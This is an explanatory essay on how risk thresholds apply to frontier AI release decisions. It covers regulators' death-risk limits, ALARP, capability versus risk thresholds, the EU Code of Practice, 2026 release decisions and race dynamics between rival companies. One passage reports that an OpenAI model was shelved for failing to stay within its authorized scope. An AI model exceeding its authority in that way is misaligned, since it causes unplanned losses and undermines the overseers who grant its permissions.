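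In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung point out that any test of acceptable risk reflects an ethical view, although its users rarely state it. A limit on the likelihood and severity of harm mostly reflects concern for total welfare. Regulators can account for fairness by varying the limit. For example, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. Regulators can also consult the public before they set a limit, and some tests of acceptable risk explicitly include the consent of the people affected as a criterion.

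Defenders of release reply that refusing to release an agent also harms people. In the earlier hospital example, the agent cut the share of patients with a missed injury from 2% to 1%. If the hospital refuses to use the agent for its next 10,000 patients, about 100 more of them will have a missed injury. These patients didn't consent to the clinicians' error rate, and the hospital could identify them by name afterward. RAND uses the same reasoning to argue against waiting for near-perfect self-driving vehicles.

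Some people answer that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. That distinction is hard to apply to a hospital, which is responsible for its patients' care whichever method it uses. It is more persuasive when a company exposes strangers to a new danger. The case for a strict limit is therefore strongest when the people at risk were safe before and share none of the gains, and weakest when the agent replaces something that already puts the same people at greater risk.

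### How regulators cap the risk of mass deaths

Regulators of dangerous industries usually set one limit on an individual's chance of dying and a separate limit for groups. Koessler and colleagues found that many regulators set the individual limit at one in a million per year. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's annual risk of death from any one plant is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

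An individual limit alone doesn't distinguish frequent small accidents from rare large ones. A plant that exposes each of a million people to a one-in-a-million annual risk might kill about one person a year, or all of them at once every million years on average. Regulators therefore also set societal limits, which tighten as the number of possible deaths rises. They often draw these limits on a chart with the number of deaths, *N*, on one axis and the frequency of accidents, *F*, on the other.

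A simple version caps the frequency of accidents that kill *N* or more people at *C*/*N*^*a*, where *C* sets the overall strictness and *a* sets how quickly the limit tightens as *N* grows. The next table uses invented figures, and both of its limits allow an accident with at least ten deaths once in 10,000 years.

| Deaths | Limit with *a* = 1 | Limit with *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | once in 10,000 years | once in 10,000 years |
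| 100 or more | once in 100,000 years | once in a million years |
| 1,000 or more | once in a million years | once in 100 million years |

With *a* = 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. This is close to expected-value reasoning, because frequency times deaths is the same in every row. With *a* = 2, the accident must be a hundred times rarer. The regulator then gives large disasters extra weight, which is closer to the bounded-downside rule.

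A survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found that regulators' limits on the yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. British regulators considered one in a million acceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while Swiss regulators considered even one in a billion unacceptable for fixed installations and tunnels. The activities differ, but a hundred-thousandfold range suggests that an AI company can't simply copy a limit from another industry.

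A single hard limit also gives a firm no reason to reduce a risk that is already below it. Many regulators therefore use two limits. An activity whose risk is above the upper limit can't go ahead, however much it earns. If the risk is between the two limits, the firm must make it as low as reasonably practicable, a principle that comes from Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. The firm has to keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit.

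Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year and prevents an average of 0.1 deaths a year. At $10 million per life, the annual benefit is $1 million, so a firm that only compared costs with benefits wouldn't buy it. If the regulator considers a cost disproportionate only when it is more than three times the benefit, the firm must buy it. The same safeguard would be optional at $4 million a year. Supporters value this pressure to keep reducing risk, while critics call the principle vague and say it can discourage innovation. The system applies bounded downside to the highest risks and a version of expected value that favors safety to those in the middle.

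The effect of these limits also depends on whether risks are counted separately or together. American aerospace regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three rocket-launch hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast). They replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is close to the old total of 90. Without a combined limit, an AI company could divide one large risk into many small categories, each of which passes.

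A few regulators have tried to calculate how much benefit justifies a death. Maritime regulators used aviation's ratio of benefit to deaths, since aviation has good statistics and a strong safety record. They measured benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because revenue may leave out much of the benefit, such as scientific advances.

### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

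Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A compute threshold concerns how much computation was used in training. A capability threshold concerns what the model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A risk threshold concerns the likelihood and severity of a harm. For example, a company could decide that releasing a model must not raise the annual chance of a successful biological attack by more than 0.01 percentage points.

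Only a risk threshold addresses what people care about. A threshold based on capability alone can be too strict, because a capable model may be safe if few people would misuse it or if society has good defenses. But nobody can yet estimate the risk well. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the evidence is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers.

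Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds first and use them to help set capability thresholds. A company would trace how a capability could lead to harm, then estimate the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable without further safeguards. In most decisions, it would check only whether the model has reached that level. Both kinds of threshold should inform the decision without settling it. A company that crosses a risk threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, instead of automatically stopping the release.

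Setting a threshold in advance keeps a company from moving it to suit the results, but it also gives the company more reason to adjust the estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that different assessors could each estimate one step of a biological attack, from the original idea to the release of the weapon, without estimating the overall risk. This makes it harder for any one person to aim for a convenient total. Small biases can still compound. If five assessors each give a probability 20% too low, the combined estimate is about a third of the correct figure.

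The European Union takes a similar approach. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. For each systemic risk, a company that signs the Code defines tiers of risk, mainly by capability, and explains why it would accept the risk at each tier. It must include a safety margin and may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. This is a bounded-downside rule in form, because profit can't make up for an unacceptable risk. But the Code sets no numerical probability, so the company largely chooses how strict the limit is.

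Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to set these limits, because the public bears the harm. Until regulators do, companies set them each time they release a model, whether or not they say so.

### Release decisions in 2026

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It names levels of capability in areas such as cybersecurity and requires stronger safeguards at each level. OpenAI called the levels in its original framework "risk thresholds", but Koessler and colleagues classify them as capability thresholds because they don't specify how likely a harm would be.

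In September 2026 OpenAI rated the cybersecurity skills of GPT-6 Astra Critical, its highest level. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers and released a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests. This resembles the bounded-downside rule, since the possible severity of misuse determined who got access. The restriction also kept most of the model's benefits, much as the cap on harm did for the firm with $10 million.

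Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed to stay reliably within its authorized scope, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This requirement appears closer to a minimum success rate, where success includes staying in scope. Its purpose is probably still to prevent severe harm, because an agent that exceeds its authority could cause losses that nobody has planned for.

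Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy takes more account of competitors. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), version 3.0 dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles expected-value reasoning with a different baseline, because the company compares its own release with a world in which others go ahead rather than one in which nobody does.

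The three reasons concern a level of capability, a model's conduct in tests and a company's position relative to its rivals. None includes a probability of harm or an expected value, so an outsider can't calculate how much risk each company accepted or what it thought the benefits were worth. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues had already found that companies didn't appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm.

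### When rivals will release anyway

The argument about competitors has some merit. If another company will certainly release an equally dangerous model, holding back prevents little harm and gives up the benefits. It may also reduce the more careful company's influence over how the technology develops.

But two companies can use this argument to justify a risk that neither would accept alone. Suppose the annual chance of a disaster is 1% if neither releases its model, 3% if one does and 3.2% if both do. Each company has promised not to add more than 0.5 percentage points. Each assumes the other will release, calculates that its own release adds only 0.2 points, and goes ahead, claiming to have kept its promise. Together they have added 2.2 points, more than four times the limit each company set.

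When a danger already exists, Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring how much AI increases the risk, but they say it is unclear whether the baseline should include competitors' current systems, let alone expected ones. They warn that if it does, each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A regulator can avoid this by setting one limit for all companies together, or by measuring each release against a world without any of the models.

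A company acting alone can at least avoid treating a rival's release as certain. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that the rival will go ahead, its own release adds an average of

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.56 percentage points,

which is above the limit of 0.5. The 20% chance that the rival holds back contributes most of this figure. The chance may also depend on what the company does, because a rival that is waiting to see whether others show restraint is more likely to hold back if they do.
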